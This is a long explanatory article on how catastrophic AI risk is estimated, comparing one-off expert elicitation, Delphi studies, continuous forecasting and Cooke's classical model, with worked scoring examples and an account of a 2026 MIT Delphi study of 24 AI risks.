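# One-off expert elicitation and continuous forecasting as ways to estimate catastrophic AI risk

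## The two formats and how their forecasts are scored

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk are probabilities that people assign to outcomes such as a pandemic engineered with AI's help, the loss of human control over advanced AI systems, or human extinction. Governments want these estimates for setting budgets and priorities. A U.S. law passed in 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report expert estimates of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, and to repeat the report every ten years. The threats it covers include emerging technologies, but it requires separate figures for each threat only "where reasonably feasible and credible". The research organisation RAND (2024) assessed AI alongside asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and likewise estimated likelihoods only where it found that feasible.

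Analysts can roughly estimate the rate of asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions from the record of past ones, but AI catastrophe has no such record. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction through AI is so unlike anything in the past that no reference class, meaning a set of similar cases whose frequency gives the odds, can yield a number fit for policymaking. This is a good objection to presenting such a number as a measurement. But governments still have to rank their risks, and Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that trading one risk against another requires quantities. So officials ask people for estimates. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes experts falling back on best guesses for lack of data, and allows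 that those guesses may be the best evidence available. When Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources on existential hazards, 45% rested at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source that dealt with AI.

### Who answers, and what comes out

In one-off elicitation, organisers pick experts, write the questions and set an end date, and the experts state probabilities or quantities under a fixed procedure. In a Delphi study, the best-known procedure, the experts answer anonymously, a facilitator sends round a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may then revise. There are at least two rounds, and people with extreme answers have to justify them. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) has the experts argue directly with one another between two rounds of private estimates. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts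 who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. Each procedure produces a dated set of numbers, usually with a range and some reasons. The numbers need not be probabilities of catastrophe. For example, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, ran an online Delphi with 24 American experts to find out which measures would do most to lower the risk.

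In continuous forecasting, people can revise their forecasts at any time until resolution, when a known outcome settles the question. The participants are often volunteers who sign up on a website, sometimes traders on a prediction market (where the price of a contract that pays out if the event happens serves as the probability), and lately language models. Organisers may also recruit superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments. The questions have to be narrow enough to settle, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would remain President of Syria through 31 January 2012, an example from *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025), which analyses a four-year geopolitical tournament. A forecast stands until its owner changes it, and the organisers record it every day, which produces a curve of probabilities over time.

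A repeated panel falls between the two formats. Organisers question the same people at intervals, such as every few months. They control who answers, as in a one-off exercise, and can also see how the estimates change between rounds.

### Calibration, the Brier score and aggregation

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 25% chance to each of forty events is well calibrated at 25% if ten of them happen. If twenty happen, the forecasts were far too low.

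To be useful, a forecaster has to be sharp as well as calibrated, which means pushing probabilities towards 0 or 100% when the evidence allows. Where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says "10%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a forecaster separates likelier events from less likely ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* how the average score over many questions breaks into parts. Suppose 20 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 20% every time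 averages 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A sharper forecaster gives fifty questions 10% and the other fifty 30%, and 5 events happen in the lower group and 15 in the higher. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.15. The 0.01 improvement is the squared distance of each group from the overall 20%. The score would be higher if the actual frequencies in the two groups differed from the stated 10% and 30%.

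The score is also "proper", meaning that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 5% expects a score of 0.0475 from reporting 5% and a slightly worse 0.05 from reporting zero.

Published scores are not always on the same scale. Schuler and colleagues add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, so a 50% forecast scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. Even on the same scale, scores from different tournaments can't be compared directly, because some questions are harder to predict than others. On the undoubled scale, a forecaster who says 10% every day in the dry town averages 0.09, while one who says 50% every day, with equally little effort, in a town where it rains every other day averages 0.25.

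Aggregation combines many forecasts into one. If five experts put a risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5%, but the mean is 15.6% because of the one expert at 60%. Whoever combines the forecasts has to choose a method, and that choice can change the estimate more than another round of discussion would.

There is a solid mathematical reason to aggregate forecasts. Suppose two forecasters give 60% and 80% and the event happens. They score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, where lower is better. Their average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. MacKay shows that this holds for proper scores generally: the average forecast scores better than the forecasters do on average. The average forecast can still be poor. If the experts have all read the same papers and share the same blind spot, averaging doesn't remove it.

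Medians can also mislead when organisers ask for conditional forecasts, as they often do for AI risk. A conditional forecast is the probability of an event given that something else happens first. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligent AI at 10%, 40% and 80%, and the chance of catastrophe if it arrives at 50%, 5% and 40%. Both medians are 40%, and multiplying them gives a 16% risk. But the experts' own overall risks are 5%, 2% and 32%, with a median of 5%. Beard and colleagues warn about this problem. A headline figure calculated from medians may not match the view of any expert on the panel.

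### Why catastrophe forecasts can hardly be scored

An optimist might estimate a 0.5% chance of an AI catastrophe within some period, and a pessimist 5%. If no catastrophe happens in that period, the optimist's Brier score is 0.005² = 0.000025 and the pessimist's is 0.05² = 0.0025.

The hundredfold difference in their scores is almost no evidence for the optimist over the pessimist. The strength of the evidence depends on the probability each gave to what happened. Nothing happened, which the optimist had given a probability of 99.5% and the pessimist 95%, and 0.995 / 0.95 is about 1.05. An observer who began at even odds between the two should now favour the optimist by about 1.05 to 1.

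Each question that ends without the event multiplies the odds in favour of the lower forecast by 0.995 / 0.95, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes ln 20 / ln(0.995 / 0.95), or about 65 such questions. If the forecasts are annual probabilities, that takes 65 years. A single catastrophe would favour the higher forecast by a factor of ten and cancel about fifty of the results without one. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Sixty-five questions about different AI disasters would provide far fewer than 65 separate tests if the disasters all depend on the same few laboratories building the same kind of system.

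Seismologists face a milder version of this problem, because earthquakes do happen. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compared a forecast of 0.1% with one of 0.033% over 10,000 simulated outcomes, and declared a winner only when the evidence was strong enough to rule out a tie. Even with that many outcomes, the Brier score failed to produce a winner 79% of the time when the true probability was 0.1%, and 85% of the time when it was 0.033%.

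Some researchers would switch to the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, prefer it because the Brier score hardly separates small probabilities. If the catastrophe happened, the optimist and the pessimist would have Brier scores of 0.99 and 0.90, both very poor, but log scores of −5.3 and −3.0, where higher is better. A forecaster who had said zero would score minus infinity, which no later forecasts could offset, so the log score gives people a stronger reason not to round a small risk down to zero. It doesn't help if no catastrophe happens, because the gap between the two log scores is then the logarithm of the same factor of 1.05, or about 0.05.

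*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) proves that judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened breaks any proper score. If only disasters count, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time, and the people who did so will look prescient.

So the evidence on accuracy has to come from other questions that resolve soon and often, and it takes many of them to tell forecasters apart. MacKay calculates that after 100 evenly balanced questions, a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off still has a 16% chance of outscoring someone who knows the true probabilities. After 400 questions, the chance is 2%. Few experts on any AI panel have answered 100 questions that resolved.

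Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to assess than forecasts on ordinary questions. Someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may or may not be good at forecasting extinction, and Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to find out how the two skills relate. Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because questions that settle quickly bear only loosely on existential risk, while questions that bear on it directly may take decades to settle. They suggest clusters of early-warning indicators and reciprocal scoring, in which separate teams of proven forecasters predict each other's median answers. The teams get feedback within days, even on questions about 2100, but their scores measure only how well they predict each other, so two teams that share a mistake will both score well. Whether good performance on one kind of question carries over to the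 other should be checked case by case. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked the same specialists and superforecasters about short-run and long-run threats, which at least allows a comparison.

### Four tests, and a confusion about deadlines

Four tests apply to any of these exercises, from a two-day workshop to a website with no closing date. The first is accuracy, meaning how well forecasts from the same people or method have done on questions that have resolved, and how closely those questions resemble the catastrophe. The second is updating, or how far the forecasts moved when evidence arrived. The third is attrition (participants leaving before the end) and fatigue (participants making less effort as the questions pile up). The fourth is usefulness for decisions, since a number that suits a report published every ten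 years may not help an official who must decide this month whether a company can release a model.

Attrition can change the median forecast even when nobody changes their mind. In the earlier example of five experts at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median would double from 5% to 10% if the two least worried experts dropped out.

Updating is the hardest of the four to interpret. Beard and colleagues discuss a study of sea-level rise whose organisers asked experts the same question two years apart, without letting them look up their first answers. An expert whose answer changed may have been guessing both times or may have learned something in between, and the two answers alone are not enough to tell which. Some weighting schemes nonetheless treat consistent answers as a sign of good judgement.

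In continuous forecasting, scores improve as a deadline approaches even if forecasters learn nothing new about the underlying risk. Suppose an event has a steady 1% chance of happening each month, and the question is whether it will happen by the end of the year. The correct forecast is about 11% in January and, if the event has not happened, about 6% in July and 1% in December. If the year ends without the event, the Brier score of the correct forecast improves from about 0.013 in January to 0.0001 in December, although the risk is still 1% a month.

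Real updating means changing one's view of the monthly rate, for example after a near miss or a new safeguard. It shows most clearly when the time left until the deadline is held fixed. One way to do this is to ask repeatedly about "the next twelve months", so that the window rolls forward. Another is to take forecasts made on the same question on the same day and compare the ones people had just revised with the ones they had left alone. If a panel's January estimate is compared with a website's November forecast, the website would score better even if its users were no better than the panel, because its forecast was made closer to the deadline.

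The ordinary Brier score in a forecasting tournament rewards waiting, as Schuler and colleagues explain, because it averages only over the days on which a person had a forecast standing. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and ends in "yes". Anna forecasts 60% from the first day and moves to 90% for the last ten days, while Ben makes his first forecast on day 91, at 90%. Anna's average is 0.145 and Ben's is 0.01 (lower is better), although their forecasts were identical on every day that both had one. If the organisers instead give Ben the coin-flip score of 0.25 for each day he was absent, his average becomes 0.226, which is worse than Anna's. In the four-year tournament that Schuler and colleagues analysed, probability training and teamwork were associated with slightly better ordinary Brier scores, but the advantage vanished under scores that took timing into account.

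The problem nearly disappears for the longest questions. A 5% risk of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years, falls only to about 4.9% after two years without a catastrophe. If a panel's median on that question halves in two years, the approaching deadline explains almost none of the drop. The members changed their minds or answered carelessly, or the panel's membership changed.

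## Cooke's classical model: weighting experts by tested performance

Few experts on AI risk have a scored record of past forecasts. The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s, creates a short record for each expert during the elicitation. Experts answer seed questions alongside the target questions, the ones the organisers need answered. Researchers have used the method on nuclear safety, volcanoes, food poisoning and melting ice sheets.

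The method assumes that people who judge their own uncertainty well on questions we can check will also do so on questions nobody can check yet. Its usefulness for estimating the risk of AI catastrophe depends almost entirely on whether that assumption holds.

### From three numbers to a weight

Hanea and Nane (2021) describe the full procedure in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. An expert answers each question with three values, usually the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the first value, an even chance of being below the second, and a 5% chance of being above the third. The questions must be about quantities measured in units such as tonnes or dollars, rather than whether an event will happen.

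The three values create four intervals. If the expert's quantiles are right, true answers should fall into them with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. After N seeds, the organisers work out the shares s₁ to s₄ that actually fell into each interval and calculate

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

An empty interval adds zero. T is zero for a perfect match and grows as the observed shares move away from the expected ones. For a well-calibrated expert and independent seeds, T roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve from which the organisers can read the chance that bad luck alone would produce a mismatch at least this large. That chance, a p-value, is the calibration score:

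C = P(χ²₃ ≥ T)

Practitioners often call C "statistical accuracy", and by convention they count an expert as statistically accurate if C is above 0.05.

An expert could score well on C by giving very wide ranges, so the organisers also reward sharpness with an information score. For each question they take the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles (and the true answer, for a seed), extend it by 10% at each end, and measure the shares r₁ to r₄ of this full range that the expert's four intervals cover. The score is

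I = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

averaged over the questions. An expert who spreads the probability evenly over the full range scores zero. On a range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, so halving the width roughly doubles the score.

An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, as long as C reaches a cut-off α:

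w = C × I / (sum of C × I over all experts with C ≥ α), and w = 0 if C < α

To choose α, the organisers try each expert's calibration score as the cut-off. For each cut-off, they combine the remaining experts and score the combination on the seeds as if it were one more expert. They then keep the cut-off that gives the highest C × I. This often eliminates nearly all the experts. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed, one expert received all the weight. Hanea and Nane argue that an expert with zero weight isn't worthless, because the experts who kept their weight had usually already contributed the same knowledge.

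The last step is to average the experts' probability distributions using these weights. Averaging their quantiles would be easier, but it can produce a range that no expert believes. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely, while averaging the distributions keeps most of the probability in the two original ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives a real example. The US Centers for Disease Control asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the averaged distributions had medians close to 200, both with and without performance weights.

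### Three experts and ten seeds

Suppose Clara, Daniel and Ella each answer the same ten seed questions. All ten true answers fall inside Clara's 90% ranges, five above her medians and five below. Four fall outside Daniel's ranges, and eight fall outside Ella's.

Clara's shares are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so T = 20 × [2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45)] = 2.11, and the chance of a mismatch at least that large is 0.55. She loses a little for having no misses, since a 90% range should miss about one time in ten. Nobody can score 1 on ten seeds, because a perfect match would need half an answer in each outer interval. The highest possible score is 0.83, for a pattern of 1/4/4/1.

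The weights also depend on the information scores. Suppose Clara's ranges are fairly wide (a score of 0.55), Daniel's are half as wide (1.15), and Ella is close to certain about everything (3.2, the score for quantiles of 49, 50 and 51 on a range from 0 to 100).

| Expert | Seeds in the four intervals | T | Calibration score C | Information score I | C × I | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
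| Clara | 0 / 5 / 5 / 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 72% |
| Daniel | 2 / 3 / 3 / 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 28% |
| Ella | 4 / 1 / 1 / 4 | 27.25 | 0.0000052 | 3.2 | 0.000017 | 0.004% |

Ella's narrow ranges don't make up for her low calibration score, because she would need an information score about 19,000 times Daniel's to match his weight. Any cut-off between her calibration score and Daniel's removes her and barely changes the result. A cut-off above 0.10 would also remove Daniel and give Clara all the weight. With equal weights, Ella's near-certain and mostly wrong answers would make up a third of the result.

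Clara's ranking above Daniel is much less secure. If one of Daniel's four misses had landed inside his range, giving a pattern of 2/3/4/1, his calibration score would be 0.31 and he would have 54% of the weight to Clara's 46%. The same change would raise Ella's score only to about one in 10,000. Ten seed questions can identify a very overconfident expert, but they can't reliably rank two decent ones.

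Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into differences between scores above 0.05. In their example, two experts give identical ranges on ten seed questions, but four of the first expert's medians are exactly right. The first expert scores 0.39 and the second 0.83, because the formula counts a true answer that equals the median as falling in the interval below it.

### The validation record

Colson and Cooke analysed 33 studies dating from 2006 to March 2015. The 320 experts they analysed had established reputations and answered questions about their own fields, but only 87 (27%) were statistically accurate. More than half had statistical accuracy scores below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In about a fifth of the studies, no expert was statistically accurate.

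Reputation doesn't identify the experts who perform well. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of each other matched their years of experience and publication records, but not their performance on the test questions.

Experts differ a lot, and most of them are overconfident or biased. Weighting them by performance may still not help, because an expert who does well on ten seed questions may just have been lucky. The best test would use the true answers to the target questions, but these rarely become available. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore split the seeds. They set the weights on 80% of a study's seeds, compared the weighted combination with an equal-weight one on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher in 26 of the 33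 studies. If the two schemes were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be about one in a thousand. In a later set of 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seeds, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights scored higher in 42.

Performance weighting wins on C × I because of its higher information score, I. On the held-out seed questions in the larger set, the performance-weighted combinations had an average calibration score of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. In the 33 studies they were about twice as informative, with ranges roughly half as wide. Giving up some calibration for narrower ranges is a good trade for someone budgeting for fish stocks, but less clearly good for someone worried mainly about the far end of the range.

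Performance weighting also improves single best guesses by less than it first appears. Cooke and colleagues found that the average of the experts' medians had 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted combination and 1.46 times the error of the equal-weight combination of full distributions. Equal weighting therefore had only about 13% more error than performance weighting. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for a range.

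Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts' scores reflect more than luck. In each of 49 studies, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers to each question among its members, so that every "scrambled expert" combined answers from several people, and they repeated this 1,000 times. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average calibration score would exceed those of 95% of the scrambled panels in two or three studies. It did so in 20. They estimate that the experts may have been interchangeable in about one panel in five.

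Cooke is a co-author of both comparisons, and earlier tests by other people gave mixed results. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights did better in only nine, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but none when they extended the set to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose that one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The two experts have done equally well, so the combination gives heads 50%. If one tail is left out, the 80% expert gets four times the weight of the other, and the combination gives tails only 32%. The same happens with every toss left out, whether heads or tails, so the test makes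 a sensible combination look bad.

The arithmetic is right, and a milder form of the same bias probably affects the 80/20 split too, which would make 26 out of 33 an understatement. But there is also a bias in the other direction. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that if the seeds in a study share a common cause, the held-out seeds share it too, so an expert who happened to guess right about that cause will look skilled on both sets.

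### Honesty, small samples and dependent seeds

Critics object that C × I is not a proper score for single answers, so experts may score better by answering dishonestly. For example, if Clara deliberately gave an absurdly high range on one seed question and an absurdly low one on another, her pattern could change from 0/5/5/0 to 1/4/4/1, and her calibration score could rise from 0.55 to 0.83.

Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, answers that proper scores for single answers have a worse defect when used to compare experts. An expert who gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads gets the same total score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, because each toss earns the same score either way. This is a good reason not to add up Brier scores here. The classical model avoids the problem by comparing whole sets of answers with whole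 sets of outcomes. Cooke has proved that, as the number of seeds grows without limit, experts get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, but the proof doesn't cover ten seeds.

Ten seeds are also few for the statistical test. For a perfectly calibrated expert, an average of only half a true answer would fall in each outer interval, so T doesn't follow the chi-squared distribution closely. Cooke accepts that ten seeds reveal only large differences between experts, but argues that such differences are usual in panels. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst one's.

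Hanea and Nane would use at least 15 seeds for a study with up to 35 target questions and a workshop of at least a day. Answering more seeds tires experts, and Hanea and Nane mention randomly mixing seeds and targets so that fatigue doesn't affect only one kind of question. Dropout has hardly been a problem in these short exercises. Colson and Cooke excluded only two people from their analysis for leaving seeds unanswered.

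Adding seeds doesn't help much if they all depend on the same thing. Calleo describes a panel on political violence in which eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight regions in 2016. A worldwide surge that year would have pushed all eight answers to the same side of every expert's median, and the formula for T would have counted one surprise eight times. The standard score should fall below 0.05 for 5% of perfectly calibrated experts, but in Calleo's simulations with strongly dependent seeds, it did so for 14% with ten seeds and 68% with 100.

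His simplest correction replaces N in the formula for T with an effective number of seeds, N divided by a "design effect" that measures how correlated the seeds are. Suppose Clara, Daniel and Ella's ten seeds were equivalent to only five independent ones. Each T would halve, giving calibration scores of 0.79, 0.37 and 0.0035 and weights of about 50%, 49% and 1%. Ella would still clearly be the worst, but there would no longer be a reason to prefer Clara to Daniel.

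Calleo tested the effect of dependence between seed questions on 45 published studies with 453 experts. Under the standard calibration method, 75% of the experts score below 0.05. With a design effect of 2, which halves the effective number of seed questions, 53% do, and the weights shift by more than five percentage points in 44% of the studies. For three studies, he estimated the dependence from the data and found that sets of 21, 18 and 20 seed questions were equivalent to about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones.

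Calleo acknowledges that the correction has limits. All the experts in a study face the same set of outcomes, and those outcomes can't distinguish a shared surprise from a shared bias. The estimates also depend on which seeds are assumed to be related, so the 21 political violence seeds could be equivalent to anywhere from 8 to 15 independent ones. In his simulations, the corrected weights forecast no better than the original ones, and sometimes slightly worse. The correction is mainly useful for judging how much to trust a calibration score.

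The political violence panel also shows what the method does when every expert performs poorly. All 15 experts who answered every seed scored below 0.001, and the standard weights gave 98% to the highest scorer among them. Readers could not tell this from the final estimate alone, so a classical model study should always publish the scores along with the weights.

### How closely seeds must resemble the target

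Colson and Cooke advise against using general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, as seeds. Experts do no better on them than other people, and their scores don't predict how well they do in their own field. Hanea and Nane say the best seeds are predictions in the same field as the target, with answers due soon after the elicitation. They rank unpublished past results from the same field and predictions from a neighbouring field second. They treat past results from a neighbouring field as a last resort.

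Colson and Cooke describe a study of the North American Great Lakes whose seed questions closely matched its targets. Nine experts estimated how much damage invasive species, which arrived with ocean-going ships, had done to fishing and water use. The 13 seed questions concerned fish landings, angling days and similar figures for 2006, which government agencies had not yet published. The targets were the same figures for 2025, and for a world in which the St. Lawrence Seaway, the route those ships use, had never opened. Two experts received all the weight. Their combination had a calibration score of 0.93, against 0.04 for equal weights, and put the median damage at about $138 million a year. The estimates for a world without the seaway can never be checked, but the two experts did well on the same quantities in the same lakes, so it is reasonable to think their skill carries over.

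### Ice sheets, asked twice

Sea-level rise from melting ice sheets is a harder case, and one closer to AI catastrophe. Policymakers need estimates of it, the worst outcomes matter most, and the actual rise won't be known for decades. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published a classical model study of the question in 2013, and another in 2019 with three colleagues, including Cooke.

The ice-sheet study among Colson and Cooke's 33 had ten experts and 11 seed questions. Only two experts have any weight in the optimised combination that Hanea and Nane reproduce from the 2013 study. On the seeds that set the weights, one version of the performance-weighted combination scored higher than equal weights on calibration (0.62 against 0.49) and information (1.04 against 0.52). But on held-out seeds, performance weights scored only 0.88 times as high as equal weights.

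For the second study, the organisers questioned 20 experts on 16 seeds in 2018. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for each of the 560 ways of choosing 13 of those seeds. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them received no weight for some choices of seeds and all of it for others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that this kind of test can support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

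The headline estimate can therefore change between two studies because two or three seeds shifted the weight from one expert to another, as well as because of new knowledge or new panel members. Publishing the equal-weight estimate next to the weighted one would help to rule that out. Organisers can also bring back the same experts. During the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, which Cooke and colleagues date from 1995 to 2018, volcanologists used the classical model repeatedly with heavily overlapping groups.

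### What the seeds for AI catastrophe could be

The first difficulty is that "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" is a yes-or-no question, so experts can't give a 5% quantile for it. Cooke proposed a version of the method for such questions, but Hanea and Nane report that it needs many more seeds, that hardly anyone has used it, and that Excalibur, the standard software, doesn't support it. They also say that seeds and targets should have exactly the same format, so organisers shouldn't test experts on quantities and then ask them for the probability of an event.

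Organisers could instead ask about a quantity, such as the number of deaths from AI-enabled attacks in 2035, but a catastrophe would then lie in the part of the distribution that the method handles worst. If the lowest 5% quantile on the panel is one death and the highest 95% quantile is a million, extending that range by 10%, even on a logarithmic scale, takes it only to about four million deaths. Because of this rule for the range, the combined distribution gives zero probability to anything beyond that, including human extinction, even if no expert believes it is impossible. Organisers could also ask for a 99.9% quantile, but 15 seed questions are too few to test whether an expert's 99.9% quantiles are right, because the true value would exceed a perfect expert's quantile only about once in a thousand questions.

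The classical model therefore works better for estimating the steps that could lead to a catastrophe than for estimating the catastrophe itself. Colson and Cooke say that the ideal target is measurable in principle but not in practice, like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, for which animal data offer a starting point. Some questions about AI are similar, such as how much a chatbot raises a novice's chance of growing a dangerous virus, or how many days a team of AI agents would need to break into a power company. Good seeds for these questions would be the results of safety tests that are still running, or unpublished figures from a laboratory's own evaluations. Benchmark scores could also serve as seeds. They would probably reveal differences in accuracy between experts, since forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest, underestimated AI progress.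 The experts' answers could then be used in a larger risk model, as answers from workshops under the IDEA protocol are.

But seeds like these would test only part of what an expert on AI catastrophe must judge. Someone can predict test results very well and still be unable to judge whether a government would shut down a dangerous system in time. Colson and Cooke cite the view that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. In that case, the weights would favour the best forecasters of AI capabilities, whether or not they understood the rest of the problem.

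Calleo's objection is also particularly serious for AI. Most measurable facts about AI depend on how fast a few laboratories improve their models. If progress in one year is faster than everyone expected, all the experts will err in the same direction on most of the seeds, and their scores will all fall sharply. More seeds wouldn't solve this. Calleo calculates that, in his model, if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

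AI risk is not among the applications that Cooke and colleagues single out. The closest the method has come to AI is in combining the answers of language models. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, treated models as a panel of experts on multiple-choice exam questions. They used 20% of the questions in each subject as seeds and the rest as targets. Their weights are simpler than Cooke's, with no p-value or information score. A model's weight is proportional to exp(S), where S is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct seed answers. So a model that typically gave the correct answer a probability of 80% gets twice the weight of one that typically gave it 40%. Cooke's p-values would usually make the weights far more unequal.

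With three similar top models, the weights made little difference. With seven models of mixed quality, the weighted panel got 87.8% of the questions right on the harder of two benchmarks, against 83.8% for equal weights. The best single model got 88.0%, but it was confidently wrong on 3.3% of questions, against 1.8% for the weighted panel. The weighted panel still did well when Zheng and Zhang added fake experts that answered at random or were confidently wrong. These results fit the record with human panels, where weights help most when some members are much worse than others. The test was easy for the method, though, because the seed and target questions came from the same exam.

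## The MIT Delphi study of 24 AI risks

In June 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the 272 experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10%. In a Delphi study, experts read one another's answers and reasons, which the organisers expect to improve the estimates. The organisers usually don't test the experts, whereas those who use the classical model do, and give most of the weight to the best performers. How much weight a government should give the MIT result depends partly on how accurate past Delphi studies have been.

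### Delphi's origins and accuracy

Researchers at RAND developed Delphi during the Cold War. As heise online recounts in *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the mathematician Olaf Helmer and his assistant Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote that the method aims to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group through a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback in between. The version in Helmer-Hirschberg's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967) has four questionnaires, and the organisers invite anyone whose estimate falls outside the middle half of the answers to defend or reconsider it.

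Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that a wide spread of answers in the first round typically shrank in each later one. Convergence alone doesn't show that the group is getting closer to the truth, because people may move towards the middle to avoid standing out. RAND also published a harsh critique of its own method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and should be replaced by more rigorous questionnaire methods.

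Experiments have been more favourable to Delphi than Sackman's verdict would suggest. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed studies that compared it with other ways of combining opinions. Delphi did better than a plain average of people who never interact in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, it did better in five, worse in one and equally well in two. If Delphi were no better than averaging, it would win 12 or more of the 14 studies that weren't ties less than 1% of the time by chance. Five wins out of six is weaker evidence, since a result at least that good would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. They also warned that the typical laboratory Delphi differs in important ways from the original idea, which makes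 it hard to generalise from the results.

The questions in these experiments also tend to be much easier to check than questions about AI catastrophe. At RAND, Dalkey and Brown tested group judgement on short-range predictions and almanac questions in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*. A later experiment, *Comparing face to face meetings nominal groups Delphi and prediction markets* (2010), used ten factual questions with percentage answers, and cautions that findings about group performance generally apply only to the kind of task tested. The record is therefore a decent reason to prefer Delphi to a plain average when experts can learn from each other, but it provides little evidence on whether a Delphi panel can estimate the chance of a million deaths.

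### What the MIT panel did

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) took the 24 risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* from a catalogue that MIT researchers had compiled from 74 earlier lists. The risks range from unfair discrimination and privacy loss to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the five years to September 2030. Measured in deaths, "substantial" harm meant 1 to 99, "severe" 100 to a million, and "catastrophic" more than a million. An expert who put 5 points on negligible harm, 15 on minor, 40 on substantial, 30 on severe and 10 on catastrophic would be giving a 10% chance of catastrophe and, with the levels numbered from 1 to 5, an average severity of 3.25.

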